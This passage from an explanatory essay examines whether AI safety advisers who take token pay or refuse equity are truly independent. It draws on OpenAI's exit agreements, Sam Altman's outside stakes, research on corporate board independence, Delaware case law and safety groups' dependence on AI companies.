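
Supporters of token pay can accept all of this and reply that the sacrifice is evidence of the adviser's motives. Economists call such an act a costly signal. It works when the act is much harder for one kind of person than for another, so their choice shows which kind they are. If candidates who only want money would never work for $1, then a person who agrees to must want something else.

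The reasoning can be written as a simple condition. A candidate accepts the unpaid role if:

**Value of everything else in the role > pay forgone**

Suppose an adviser could earn $400,000 a year for the same work elsewhere but takes the role for $1. Everything else about the role must be worth more than $400,000 a year to the adviser. One person might value the chance to prevent a disaster at $350,000 and the prestige and useful contacts at $100,000, while another might value them at $50,000 and $400,000 respectively. Both would accept the role, and outsiders would see the same $1 salary.

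A large financial sacrifice is good evidence that the adviser is not there for the salary, but it may also be evidence that they would find it very hard to leave.

The sacrifice can also be smaller than it looks. A billionaire would hardly miss $400,000 a year, and an adviser who keeps a full-time job and advises the company a few hours a week gives up only a part-time consulting fee. Hendrycks, for example, was running the Center for AI Safety when he agreed to advise xAI for $1, so he gave up whatever xAI would otherwise have paid for his advice.

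Studies of chief executives give mixed evidence on whether people believe the signal. Danielova and Liao, in *The curious case of one-dollar CEO salaries*, found that share prices rose when the announcement of a $1 salary indicated an effort to align the chief executive's interests with those of shareholders. Loureiro and colleagues found no significant reaction over the three days around the announcements they studied. Even a clear rise would show only that investors were impressed, and the later returns in the Loureiro study suggest that such a reaction would not always have been justified.

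The arrangement may not last, either. Half of the chief executives in that study took a $1 salary for no more than two years in a row, and 15 of the 50 took it for only one. A safety adviser's terms can also change, so an announcement at appointment is weak evidence of the adviser's pay two years later.

We can't infer what an adviser believes about the company from even a lasting and expensive sacrifice. One person might work there for nothing because they think the company is dangerously careless and want to make it safer, while another might do so because they think it is humanity's best hope and want it to succeed. Both are sincere, but the second is much more likely to give the company the benefit of the doubt.

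## What refusing equity changes

If a company delays a model's release for six more months of testing, its share price could fall. An adviser who holds shares could then lose money, while one on a fixed salary would earn the same. Equity therefore gives advisers a financial stake in what they recommend, as well as in keeping the role.

### How a share price affects advice

Suppose an adviser holds $2 million of a company's shares and believes that a new model needs six more months of testing. If the delay cuts the share price by 10%, the adviser loses $200,000, even if nobody threatens dismissal. The fall lowers the value of both vested and unvested shares, so this loss is in addition to the cost of dissent, which covers only what the adviser would forfeit along with the role.

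The adviser bears this $200,000 loss only if the company takes the advice. An adviser with a 25% chance of persuading the company has an expected loss of $50,000, while one whose advice is certain to be taken can expect to lose the full amount. Equity is therefore most likely to distort the advice of the people the company listens to most.

Options can make the effect larger. An adviser with 100,000 options to buy shares at $80 each would gain $2 million by exercising them all when the market price is $100. If the price falls by 10%, to $90, the gain halves to $1 million. Early employees with very low exercise prices lose only about 10% in the same fall, much as a shareholder would. Recent recruits, whose exercise price is closer to the market price, have proportionally more to lose from a delay.

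An adviser who refuses equity avoids all of these losses, but colleagues who hold shares don't. On Fore's estimate of what Anthropic's employees held when the company went public, a 10% fall in the share price would cost the average employee $4.4 million. OpenAI's staff also had a lot of money at stake when its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023. An adviser without shares who recommends a delay may be asking colleagues to give up more money than most people earn in a lifetime.

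Some people do speak against their own holdings. Roytburg (2026), in *‘I’m just stuck’*, interviewed Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI in July 2026 with about $700,000 in shares he could not yet sell. The next morning he said publicly that the leading AI companies were overvalued and advised former colleagues to sell when they could. But Ho had already left, and he was warning about valuations, not asking an employer to hold back a product. He also described the shares as a "huge proportion of my net worth" and said he was stressed about what would happen to them.

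### OpenAI's exit agreements

A company can also use shares as leverage over an adviser by making the right to keep them depend on good behaviour. Unvested shares give the company this leverage without any special contract, especially just before a large batch vests. OpenAI slightly reduced its leverage over new staff in December 2025, when it reportedly told employees that it would drop a rule requiring six months' work before any equity vested (Nusca, 2025, *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*).

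Vested shares at OpenAI were less safe than employees assumed, even though such shares already belong to the holder. In May 2024 Vox revealed that the company had been asking departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity. Even admitting the agreement existed would break it, according to a passage from the Vox report quoted by Futurism.

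Documents that Vox obtained show how OpenAI pressured departing employees to sign a release of legal claims. One letter gave them 60 days to sign if they wanted to keep their vested units, OpenAI's form of equity. In two cases the paperwork expired after only seven days, and the company resisted requests for more time to find a lawyer. When one former employee held out, OpenAI stopped warning that it could cancel his equity and warned instead that it could exclude him from future tender offers. These are organized sales in which employees of a private company can sell their shares to investors. Someone excluded from every tender offer might own shares worth millions of dollars on paper and have no practical way to sell them.

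The founding documents of the company that handled OpenAI's equity went further, letting OpenAI reduce a dismissed employee's vested holding to zero at its "sole and absolute discretion". Altman apologized, saying he had not known about the provision for cancelling equity and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Vox pointed out that Altman had signed the founding documents in April 2023.

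Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. He stood to lose equity that TIME valued at about $2 million and that he estimated made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. He was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining, but he could criticize the company. He then joined other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind in an open letter calling for a "right to warn" the public about dangers from AI without fear of reprisal.

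Kokotajlo's refusal is better evidence of independence than refusing equity at the start of a job. He was leaving, so he had little to gain from OpenAI, and he risked the money so that he could speak. His case also shows that holding equity does not silence everyone. But most of the departing employees Vox learned of gave in, and a company that wants frank advice shouldn't count on hiring people who would risk most of their savings.

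OpenAI changed its terms within days of the reports. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company told former employees it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed. If OpenAI kept to this, Kokotajlo never lost the shares he had been prepared to give up. The company also released most former staff from their promises not to criticize it, keeping only the promises that were mutual.

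The message did not settle who could sell equity. TechBullion quotes a late May email in which a former employee asked OpenAI whether it would exclude anyone from tender offers or force anyone to sell. In June, the company promised not to enforce any clause that made people sell their equity back at fair market value. It also opened tender offers to former employees working for competitors, according to Newsio (2024). Current employees would still come first if people wanted to sell more shares than investors had agreed to buy. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had loosened the rules for a tender offer that December, at $210 a share.

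These promises removed the most direct threats, but OpenAI's staff still rely on the company for chances to sell their equity. OpenAI was still using tender offers in August 2026, when Calcalist saw the latest one as a possible sign that the company was in no hurry to list its shares. Staff also could not know how OpenAI would treat the next dispute. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in October twenty members of Congress questioned OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, which the company attributed to breaches of its rules on sensitive information.

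### The case for directors owning shares

Many experts on company boards would find it strange to praise an overseer for owning no shares. Starting in the 1990s, the law professor Charles Elson argued that directors monitor managers better when they have invested substantial money of their own in the company. Directors who receive only a fee can lose it by annoying the chief executive and gain nothing if the company does well, so they have a reason to be agreeable.

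Bhagat, Carey and Elson (1999) found evidence for this view in *Director ownership, corporate performance, and management turnover*. Companies tended to perform better when their outside directors held more stock, measured in dollars. Boards were also more likely to replace the chief executive of a badly performing company when those directors' holdings were larger. The second finding is especially relevant to independence, because dismissing a chief executive is about the strongest dissent a director can express.

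Both findings are correlations. Good performance can also produce large holdings, because a rising share price makes directors' shares more valuable. Directors may also buy more shares in companies they expect to do well. Later researchers separated the shares that companies require directors to own from any extra shares that directors choose to own. Required holdings were unrelated to the company's later performance, while larger voluntary holdings went with better performance. The researchers took this to suggest that voluntary holdings motivate directors, and that companies already set their requirements at about the right level. But directors who buy extra shares may instead know something good about the company's prospects.

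*Why investors want startup founders to own equity* (Goldman and Hays, 2024) discusses the similar hopes investors have for founders. A founder whose wealth depends on the company has a reason to make it succeed.

A model that leaks customers' data or gives them dangerous advice can lead to lawsuits and lost sales, and a safety adviser with shares in the company would lose money along with the other shareholders. For risks like these, equity gives an adviser a financial reason to look for problems and report them early, and an adviser who refuses equity gives up that reason.

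The argument reverses when most of the harm would fall on people who own no shares. In a catastrophe, their losses could far exceed those of shareholders, because limited liability means shareholders can lose no more than they invested. Suppose a company worth $500 billion is deciding whether to release a model that would add $10 billion to its value. The release also has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that would bankrupt the company and do $10 trillion of damage to other people.

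- **Shareholders** have a 99% chance of owning a company worth $510 billion and a 1% chance of owning nothing. On average they end up with $504.9 billion, a gain of $4.9 billion.
- **Everyone else** faces an expected loss of 1% of $10 trillion, or $100 billion.
- **An adviser with $2 million of shares** gains $19,600 on average if the release goes ahead.

A shareholder would favour this release even after fully accounting for the risk of bankruptcy. The adviser with $2 million of shares would have the same financial reason to favour it, though the public would be far better off without it. Giving the adviser more shares, as Elson recommended for directors, would strengthen that reason.

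### Sam Altman's equity

Altman is a chief executive rather than a safety adviser, but his claim to own no equity has been examined more closely than anyone else's in AI. In 2023 he told a US Senate hearing that he had no equity in OpenAI and was running it because he loved it. His salary was also small for the industry, at $76,001 for 2024, according to Fortune (2026).

Altman's 2023 claim that he had "no equity" in OpenAI was incomplete and, read literally, wrong. In May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he confirmed that he had an indirect interest through Y Combinator, a start-up investor he used to run (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, 2026). Musk's lawyer suggested that Altman had misled the Senate, according to Tech Brew. Altman has called the interest a "tiny, tiny sliver". If that is accurate, it is unlikely to have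 influenced him much, because he is a billionaire.

Altman's stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI are far larger. A document shown in court listed nine of these stakes and their values at the end of 2025, according to The Star's *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). They included $1.7 billion in Helion, which is trying to generate fusion power, $633 million in the payments company Stripe and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which works on ageing. If the Helion stake rose 10% in value, Altman would gain $170 million, more than 2,000 times his 2024 salary from OpenAI.

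Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026), which summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, reports that Altman proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion. The proposed price implied that Helion was worth about $35 billion, when its last valuation had been less than a sixth of that. Altman stayed out of the formal decision, but some employees were uneasy that he had pushed for the investment at all. OpenAI declined to invest but signed an agreement giving it the right to buy large amounts of power from Helion by 2035. Helion has since mentioned the contract to potential investors.

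Recusal, or staying out of a decision, is a reasonable precaution when a conflict affects only an occasional deal. It would not work for a safety adviser with shares in the company, because almost every important safety decision can affect the share price. The adviser would have to stay out of the discussions the company wanted advice on.

In May 2026 the House Oversight Committee (2026) told Altman it was investigating potential conflicts of interest when nonprofits' money goes into start-ups. The Decoder reported in *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO* that six Republican state attorneys general have also asked the SEC to look into claims that he pressed OpenAI to invest in companies he partly owned. Neither step is a finding that he did anything wrong.

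Altman now thinks refusing equity was a mistake. In September 2024, he denied reports that he was about to receive a giant stake (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Sam Altman denies reports he will get a gargantuan equity stake*). *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second* (Dina, 2026) reports that two years later he told *Vanity Fair* he wished he had just taken the stock, and called having none a "big trust-destroying thing". He said most people do not think about the world that way. Asked whether he did the job for power, he replied that this "would be closer to true", and added that the job was the most interesting and impactful in the world.

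It is an unusually frank answer from someone with a lot to lose besides money. Altman's experience suggests that people can become more suspicious of someone who refuses equity if they cannot see what that person wants instead.

### Stakes held through other people and companies

"No equity" usually means that an adviser owns no company shares in their own name. Several other kinds of stake can have the same effect as owning shares.

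**A spouse's shares** can benefit the whole household. Altman approached the rocket company Stoke Space about OpenAI buying it or taking a controlling stake. His husband had invested in Stoke through the family office, which manages the family's money. According to Business Today, nobody had previously reported this connection, and people close to OpenAI later said the talks were no longer active. An adviser's declaration could cover a spouse's shares, much as audit committee rules cover a spouse's consulting fees.

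**Funds** hold shares on behalf of many investors. The size of the adviser's stake can be worked out by multiplication:

**Indirect stake = value of the adviser's holding in the fund × fraction of the fund invested in the company**

If an adviser has $1 million in a broad stock-market fund with 2% of its money in an AI company, the adviser's indirect stake is $20,000, and a 10% fall in the company's shares would cost the adviser $2,000. If the same $1 million were in a small venture fund with 40% of its money in the company, the stake would be $400,000 and the loss $40,000. It makes sense to ignore the first stake and disclose the second.

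Shares in suppliers and customers are harder to assess. Companies that sell chips, electricity or data to AI companies tend to do better when AI companies grow faster, so an adviser who owns part of a supplier can lose money from a delay without owning any of the AI company. GeekWire reported that, at the trial, Musk's lawyer questioned Altman about his role in a $200 million data deal between OpenAI and Reddit at a time when Altman held a significant stake in Reddit. Altman has since sold that stake. An adviser who owns shares in a competitor, by contrast, might gain from giving advice that is too cautious.

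**Donors' holdings** may give advisers who work at nonprofits an indirect interest in a company's share price. In November 2025, OpenAI opened a delayed programme that let employees donate their equity to charity. HR Grapevine (2025) reported that the shares were then worth about $483 each, up from roughly $430 when employees sold some the month before. A charity that hopes for such gifts has a reason to want the share price to rise. An adviser paid by that charity might want the same, even while truthfully saying that they own no equity.

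### Never holding, selling, blind trusts and pledges

People who say they have dealt with a conflict of interest over shares may mean different things. The table shows what would happen if shares worth $2 million rose by 10% while the adviser was in the role.

| Arrangement | Who gains the $200,000? | What outsiders need to know |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser never held the shares | Whoever does hold them | Whether the company has promised any for later |
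| The adviser sold them before starting | The buyer | The date, the price and whether the sale was complete |
| The adviser put them in a blind trust | The adviser, unless the trustee has sold them | Whether the trustee has sold them |
| The adviser pledged to donate them | The charity, if the adviser keeps the pledge | Whether the pledge is binding, and when the gift will happen |

Never holding shares is the simplest arrangement to explain. Anthropic's trustees, for example, hold no equity in the company. But an adviser who has no shares now and expects a grant next year already has a reason to want the price to rise and to stay on good terms with the people who will decide on the grant. A written promise to accept no equity during the role, or for some years afterwards, would deal with this.

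Selling shares, or divesting, removes the adviser's interest in their future price. But the adviser still has a stake if the buyer is a relative or has agreed to pay more if the company does well. Selling may also be impossible for a while, as Ho found with his OpenAI shares. Hendrycks faced similar questions over his stake in Gray Swan, an AI security company he helped found.

In a blind trust, an independent trustee manages someone's investments without telling them what the trust buys and sells. This works fairly well for a politician with a mix of ordinary shares, who after a few years may have little idea what the trust owns. It works badly for an adviser with one large stake in a private AI company, because the adviser knows what went into the trust and the trustee may be unable to sell it. Until the trustee sells the stake, the adviser has the same reason as before to want its price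 to rise.

A pledge to donate shares changes who will benefit, but may leave the adviser caring just as much about the share price. In 2024, Altman signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise by very rich people to give away most of their wealth. Someone who sincerely makes such a promise wants to have more to give. Suppose an adviser has pledged $2 million of shares to a charity that prevents malaria. A delay that cuts the share price by 10% would cost the charity $200,000, and the adviser could feel worse about that than about a personal loss. The adviser may even find it easier to justify favouring the company when the profits will save lives. The adviser could avoid this by donating the shares before taking the role to a charity that sells them immediately.

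## Formally independent directors and the ties that rules miss

An adviser who takes no pay or shares meets a strict financial test, but there are too few such advisers for a statistical study. Thousands of company directors meet a looser test, the stock exchanges' definition of independence, and researchers can compare boards that have more of these directors with boards that have fewer.

Independent directors are only loosely comparable to safety advisers, because they can keep their board fees and shares and they have votes, which most safety advisers lack. Still, the comparison provides the best available evidence on whether people act differently when they have no financial tie to management.

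### Whether independent boards improve results

By the 1990s, many investors believed that an almost entirely independent board would watch managers more closely and so run a better company. Bhagat and Black (1998), in *The Non-Correlation between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance*, tested this on large American companies. They scored each board by subtracting the fraction of insiders, who work for the company, from the fraction of independent directors. A board of ten with seven independent directors, two insiders and one retired employee would score 0.7 − 0.2, or 0.5. Companies with higher scores did not perform better over the long term.

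Companies with low profits also tended to add independent directors, which makes the result harder to interpret. Independent boards will then often oversee weak companies even if the directors help. Bhagat and Black found no evidence that adding these directors worked, but nobody knows how the same companies would have done without them.

The pattern may also have changed over time. In *Director Ownership, Governance, and Performance*, which covers 1998 to 2007, Bhagat and Bolton (2013) found that greater board independence was correlated with worse operating performance before 2002, the year of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and with better operating performance afterwards.

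Between 1999 and 2003, Congress and the exchanges began to require independent audit committees and then boards with an independent majority. Companies that fell short had to add independent directors whether or not they were in trouble. This let researchers separate the effect of independent directors from the reasons companies choose to appoint them. In *When are outside directors effective?*, Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010) compared how performance changed at companies that had to add directors and at companies that already complied.

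On average, the extra directors made no significant difference, but the average combined two opposite effects. Duchin and colleagues ranked companies by how hard they were for outsiders to understand, using the number of stock analysts who followed each company, how much the analysts' forecasts disagreed, and how wrong the forecasts were. The table shows the changes associated with a 10% increase in the percentage of independent directors, as reported in *The Puzzle of Independent Directors* (Tung, 2011).

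| Measure of performance | Easiest quarter of companies to understand | Hardest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Return on assets | 1.3% higher | 1.7% lower |
| Tobin's Q (market value compared with the cost of replacing the company's assets) | 8.1% higher | 15.8% lower |
| Annual stock return | 3.8% higher | 2.4% lower |

This is probably because independent directors at an opaque company don't know enough to challenge its managers well. Tung had some doubts about the ranking, since companies can influence how well analysts understand them, and directors see much more than analysts do. An AI company with unreleased models and confidential test results would probably count as opaque. If so, an adviser with no ties to the company and little inside knowledge might not be much use to it. But profits and share prices are a poor measure of safety advice, because delaying a dangerous product could be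 right even if it lowered both.

Bang Dang Nguyen and Kasper Meisner Nielsen studied how share prices reacted when independent directors died suddenly (HKUST, 2011). If investors value an independent director, the company's share price should fall when that director dies. Sudden deaths suit this test because they are unrelated to how the company is doing. For an early draft, *The Value of Independent Directors* (Nguyen-Dang and Nielsen, 2008), they searched thousands of news articles and company filings for directors who had died. They kept deaths from heart attacks, strokes and accidents, and left out deaths from cancer and other illnesses that investors might have known about.

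The final study covered 229 sudden deaths between 1994 and 2007, including those of 108 independent directors. After an independent director died, the share price fell by 0.85% on average, or about $35 million at a typical company in the sample. The early draft, which used a slightly larger sample, found no significant reaction to the deaths of insiders or of "grey" directors, who don't work for the company but have other ties to it.

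Investors also seemed to distinguish among directors who all met the formal definition. The price reaction was 1.8 percentage points less negative when the current chief executive had appointed the director, a difference twice the average fall. It was also 0.16 points less negative for each year the director had served on the board, so five more years of service would nearly cancel the average fall. These figures measure what investors believed about a director, and investors cannot see what happens in a boardroom.

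### Whether independent directors dismiss failing chief executives

Dismissing a chief executive is a more direct sign of a board's independence than a rise in profits. *Board Structure and Monitoring* (Guo and Masulis, 2013) examines how the stock exchanges' 2003 rules affected such dismissals at 1,231 companies between 1996 and 2009. The rules required an independent majority on the board and fully independent committees for audit, pay and nominations. The nominating committee proposes board candidates and usually decides whether to renominate existing directors.

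After Enron collapsed, boards were under heavy public pressure and might have become stricter even without new rules. Guo and Masulis therefore compared companies that had to change their boards with similar companies that already complied. For both groups, they measured the change in how much more likely a board was to force out its chief executive after a bad year than after a good one. A year was good if the company's stock return, relative to the market, was in the top quarter of the sample, and bad if it was in the bottom quarter.

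Before the rules took effect, a bad year raised the chance of dismissal by only 1.5 percentage points at companies without an independent majority. Afterward, the gap in the chance of dismissal between good and bad years grew by 2.4 points more at these companies than at those that already complied. Dismissals remained uncommon, but this extra increase was larger than the original effect.

Independent nominating committees had a separate effect on dismissals of about 2 points, even at companies whose boards already had an independent majority. The effect was larger where the chief executive had sat on the committee. Before the reforms, 95% of companies without an independent majority also lacked a fully independent nominating committee, so earlier studies may have attributed to independent directors an effect that partly depended on who chose them. The rules for audit and pay committees had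 no significant effect on dismissals.

Some companies complied without replacing any directors. *Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) explains that the new definition let some directors reclassify themselves from non-independent to independent. They had the same colleagues and friends as before. The post fairly describes clean evidence on the average effect of the rules as "limited and contested".

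The studies' findings are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. A board can become more willing to dismiss a failing chief executive without making the company more profitable, because dismissals are rare and the replacement may be no better. For safety advice, willingness to confront the person in charge matters more than profit, so Guo and Masulis provide the strongest evidence here that formal independence changes behavior. However, the directors they studied were acting for shareholders who had just lost money, whereas an adviser who objects to a profitable release would be opposing the shareholders.

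Directors who do act against a chief executive may damage their own careers. Board Agenda's *Sacking a CEO can harm a board director's career* (2025) reports on Swiss research into chief executives forced out of companies in the S&P 1500, an index of American shares. Directors who took part in a dismissal were more likely to stop serving on company boards altogether. Those who continued typically lost seats within five years, mainly at the company where the dismissal happened, and their new seats tended to be at smaller, less prestigious companies.

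Other boards may have punished these directors for disloyalty or blamed them for letting a bad chief executive stay so long. The career damage would be a penalty for dissent only in the first case. An adviser who hopes to work elsewhere in the industry has reason to worry about such damage, even if the current role pays a dollar.

### Shared backgrounds

Exchange rules pay close attention to money and family, but a director can pass them and still be the chief executive's old friend. Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Seoyoung Kim looked for signs of such relationships in "It Pays to Have Friends", which appears in Hwang (2009), *Three Essays in Behavioral Finance*. They checked whether each director and chief executive had five things in common:

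- the same university, if they were born within three years of each other
- military service
- the region or country of their birth
- an academic discipline
- an industry they had worked in

Hwang and Kim counted a director as socially dependent on the chief executive if the two had at least two of these ties. They also added a tie when both had two things in common with the same third director. People usually find it easier to trust and get along with others who resemble them, though none of these ties proves friendship.

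From 1996 to 2005, 87% of boards at *Fortune* 100 companies had a majority of conventionally independent directors, but only 62% had a majority who were also socially independent. Hwang and Kim gave the example of Cardinal Health, a healthcare company with 13 directors in 2000. Ten were conventionally independent, but five of those had social ties to the chief executive. One came from the same home town, had attended the same university and had given the chief executive's son a job.

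Conventional board independence made no significant difference to chief executives' pay. Where a majority of the board was both conventionally and socially independent, chief executives earned $3.3 million a year less, about a quarter of the $12.8 million average. Boards with more social ties were also less likely to dismiss the chief executive, and cut pay less when the share price fell. According to Tung, even one socially dependent member on an otherwise independent audit committee was associated with a bonus about $734,000 larger.

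Hwang and Kim found that the extra chief executive pay that went with social ties predicted worse results. This fits weak oversight better than it fits an innocent explanation, which is that some of these companies might be complicated enough to need both an expensive chief executive and directors who can work closely with them. If that were the reason for the extra pay, it should not have predicted worse results.

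The study could not completely separate social ties from other kinds of influence. Tung points out that it did not control for the proportion of outside directors who joined after the chief executive took office, which other researchers had linked to higher pay. The number of socially tied directors grew over a new chief executive's tenure, so some of the apparent effect of friendship could come from control over appointments.

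A rule against these ties would be hard to write. Tung doubts that any list could cover every experience that might make a director sympathetic, and a ban on people from the same region or industry would exclude huge numbers of candidates. In AI safety, where companies already recruit advisers from a small pool, such a ban might exclude nearly everyone who understands the technology. It would be more practical for an adviser to disclose close friendships, former jobs and shared projects, and for the company to have someone without those ties review the most important decisions.

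### Appointing people who already agree

A company that can choose an adviser who already thinks well of it does not need to influence that adviser after appointment. In *Hiring Cheerleaders*, Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy (2012) studied former sell-side analysts who became directors of companies they had covered. Sell-side analysts work for banks and brokers and publish advice on whether to buy a company's shares, so these directors' opinions of the company were on record before they joined its board. They could still count as independent under the rules.

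Cohen and colleagues found that 82.0% of recommendations by analysts who later joined a company's board were "buy" or "strong buy", compared with 56.9% of all other analysts' recommendations. The future directors' optimism was strongest when the company had most to gain from it. They had worse records than their peers, so the companies were not simply choosing the best forecasters. After the appointments, the companies managed their reported earnings more and performed poorly.

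The analysts may have written favourable reports because they hoped for a board seat, or they may have sincerely admired the companies and been chosen for it. A test of pay and equity would not detect either case. The timing of the optimism makes some self-interest more likely, but the companies could also have found plenty of sincere admirers.

Suppose ten equally qualified experts privately estimate the chance that an AI company's next model will cause serious harm, and their answers run from 1% to 10%. If the company appoints the expert who said 1%, it gets an honest adviser who may work unpaid and never yield to pressure, but the advice will still be far more reassuring than the experts' average estimate of 5.5%. Outsiders can't detect this kind of selection from an adviser's pay, but they can look for it in what the adviser wrote about the company before the appointment.

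In "Beyond Beholden" (2019), the law professor Da Lin focused more on what happens after a director's appointment, in companies that have a controlling shareholder. Courts have usually asked whether a director is already beholden to that shareholder, for instance because of a job or a past favour. Lin argued that they should also consider what the director might hope to receive later, such as a seat on the board of another company the shareholder controls.

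A contract for a token salary of $1 a year covers only what the adviser is paid now. An adviser could serve on those terms for two years and then accept a well-paid job at the company, a research grant, or a position in another business that its founder owns. Nobody has to promise these rewards in advance. If earlier advisers who were easy to work with received them, the current adviser can infer that being easy to work with is rewarded. A promise to refuse equity after leaving would therefore have to cover jobs and grants as well, including those from the controlling shareholder's other businesses.

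### Friendship in the Delaware courts

Judges can consider relationships that a general rule would miss, because they look at particular people and a particular decision. Delaware's courts have done this mostly in derivative suits, which shareholders bring on a company's behalf, often against its own directors. Because the claim belongs to the company, independent directors may decide whether to pursue it.

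In a 2003 case about the software company Oracle, a committee of two Stanford University professors wanted to end a suit against several directors. Tung describes the committee's ties to the defendants. One defendant was a Stanford professor who had taught one of the committee members and served with him on the steering committee of a university policy institute. A second defendant was a Stanford alumnus who had directed millions of dollars in donations to the university and chaired the same institute's advisory board. Oracle's chief executive, also a defendant, had given Stanford millions and was considering giving more.

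The judge, Leo Strine, was not satisfied that the professors were impartial and refused to dismiss the suit. They would have had to decide whether to accuse a colleague and important benefactors of their university of serious wrongdoing, a conflict that did not involve their own pay. Tung adds that they could still have counted as independent under the New York Stock Exchange's lenient rules on charitable gifts.

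A year later, in *Beam v. Stewart*, the Delaware Supreme Court took a narrower view of friendship. Martha Stewart, the television presenter, controlled about 94% of the votes in her company. A shareholder argued that some of the other directors were too close to her to decide fairly whether the company should sue her. They moved in the same social circles, had attended the same wedding and described one another as friends. The court decided that this was not enough, and that the shareholder needed facts suggesting that a director would rather risk their reputation than the relationship.

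The results differ partly because Oracle's committee had to show that it was independent, whereas in *Beam* the shareholder had to give the court a reason to doubt the directors' independence. An AI company that asks the public to trust its adviser is more like Oracle's committee, so it should provide evidence that the adviser is independent.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a deadly outbreak of listeria. One director had started as an assistant to the chief executive's father and risen to become the company's finance chief. The family had also led a campaign that raised $450,000 for a local college, which named a building after the director. The lower court had been impressed that he once voted against the chief executive on a governance question. The Delaware Supreme Court still doubted that he could decide impartially whether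 to sue the chief executive, since voting against someone is much easier than suing them.

That distinction helps in judging safety advisers. An adviser who has asked for extra tests or objected to a policy's wording has shown some independence. Recommending that the company cancel its most important release, or telling a regulator that the chief executive has misled the public, would strain the relationship far more.

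Delaware moved back towards formal tests in March 2025, when its legislature passed Senate Bill 21. Under the law, a court reviewing a deal that involves a conflict of interest must generally presume that a listed company's director is disinterested if the director is not a party to the deal and the board has determined that they meet the stock exchange's test of independence. Overcoming the presumption requires "substantial and particularized facts" about a material interest or relationship. The law also provides that nomination by someone with a stake in the deal is not, by itself, evidence against a director.

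Shareholders challenged the statute, and the Delaware Supreme Court upheld it in 2026 in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy*. Companies now have more certainty about which directors can approve a deal. However, shareholders need better evidence of a friendship or shared institution before it counts against a director's independence, and they rarely know much about directors' private lives. A judge can still consider such ties, but a company's statement that its director is "independent" now has more legal force than the research on social ties would justify.

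### What safety groups need from AI companies

Many AI safety advisers are in a similar position to the Oracle professors, since they often have their main job at a university or nonprofit. An adviser may take nothing from the company while their employer relies on it heavily. A group that evaluates models needs access to them, preferably before release, or it may have little new to publish. Its experiments can require a lot of computing power. It also needs donors, some of whom may work for AI companies or own their shares, and its researchers may want to work at those companies one day.

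Suppose the head of a small nonprofit advises an AI company for $1 a year, and the company gives the nonprofit model access and computing worth $1 million a year. If public criticism had a 20% chance of ending both the role and the support, the expected loss would be 20 cents a year in salary for the adviser and $200,000 a year in support for the nonprofit. An adviser who had hired the nonprofit's staff and knew their families might find the nonprofit's loss harder to ignore than a threat to the adviser's own pay.

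Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI but relies on the company for computing and workspace during its assessments, so "unpaid" describes only part of the relationship. This reliance does not make Transluce's findings unreliable, and it would be odd to make a nonprofit pay for computers to test a rich company's models.

AI companies can also depend on their evaluators. A company that wants outsiders to believe its safety claims needs evaluators with good reputations, and would look bad if it dropped one for publishing an unwelcome result. A group that works with five companies has less to fear from any one of them than a group with a single partner. Evaluators would be more independent still if governments or universities supplied computing, or if companies had to give qualified evaluators access under published rules.

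Cutting every tie would create the problem Duchin and colleagues found at opaque companies. A group with no access to unreleased models could criticize the developer freely but would know much less about those models. For most evaluators, the realistic aim is to keep access and make it hard for the company to withdraw it as punishment.

### Hendrycks's allegation about silence

In November 2026, Dan Hendrycks alleged that this kind of dependence was keeping safety groups quiet about Anthropic. His group, the Center for AI Safety, had organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that can improve itself while using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public. The statement appeared the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Hendrycks said some safety groups agreed with it but feared that signing would damage their relationships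 or funding. He did not name the groups.

Constantin (2026) reported in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the Center for AI Safety said Anthropic had weakened its safety policy in February by dropping unilateral commitments to pause, and had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The statement concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". These accusations were serious enough that a group friendly with Anthropic might well have hesitated to sign, since it would be awkward to then ask Anthropic for early access to its next model.

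But there are other reasons not to sign. A group might agree that Anthropic had weakened its commitments and still think it safer than its competitors. It might never sign open letters, or believe it can achieve more in private. Some people may have told Hendrycks they were worried about funding because that was easier than telling him his statement was unfair. Hendrycks also had his own interests, since he had organized the statement and previously advised xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors.

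Many people in AI safety did sign, including Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, and the heads of ControlAI and PauseAI. Several of these organisations campaign for strict limits on AI development, which requires little help from AI companies. Nobody from the four groups that OpenAI has allowed to work inside it appears on the published list. Dependence on AI companies may have discouraged them from signing, or evaluators may simply prefer to publish test results and stay out of campaigns.

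Hendrycks did not name the groups, so nobody can check whether they depended on Anthropic or its shareholders, or ask them why they declined to sign. A researcher could learn more by asking many safety groups, in confidence, whether they agreed with each sentence of the statement and where they got their money, computing and model access. Fear would be a convincing explanation if groups that relied on Anthropic agreed with the statement as often as other groups but signed it much less often. It would be more convincing if those same groups had readily signed similar criticism of companies they did not rely on.

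## Who appoints, who dismisses and who guarantees the pay

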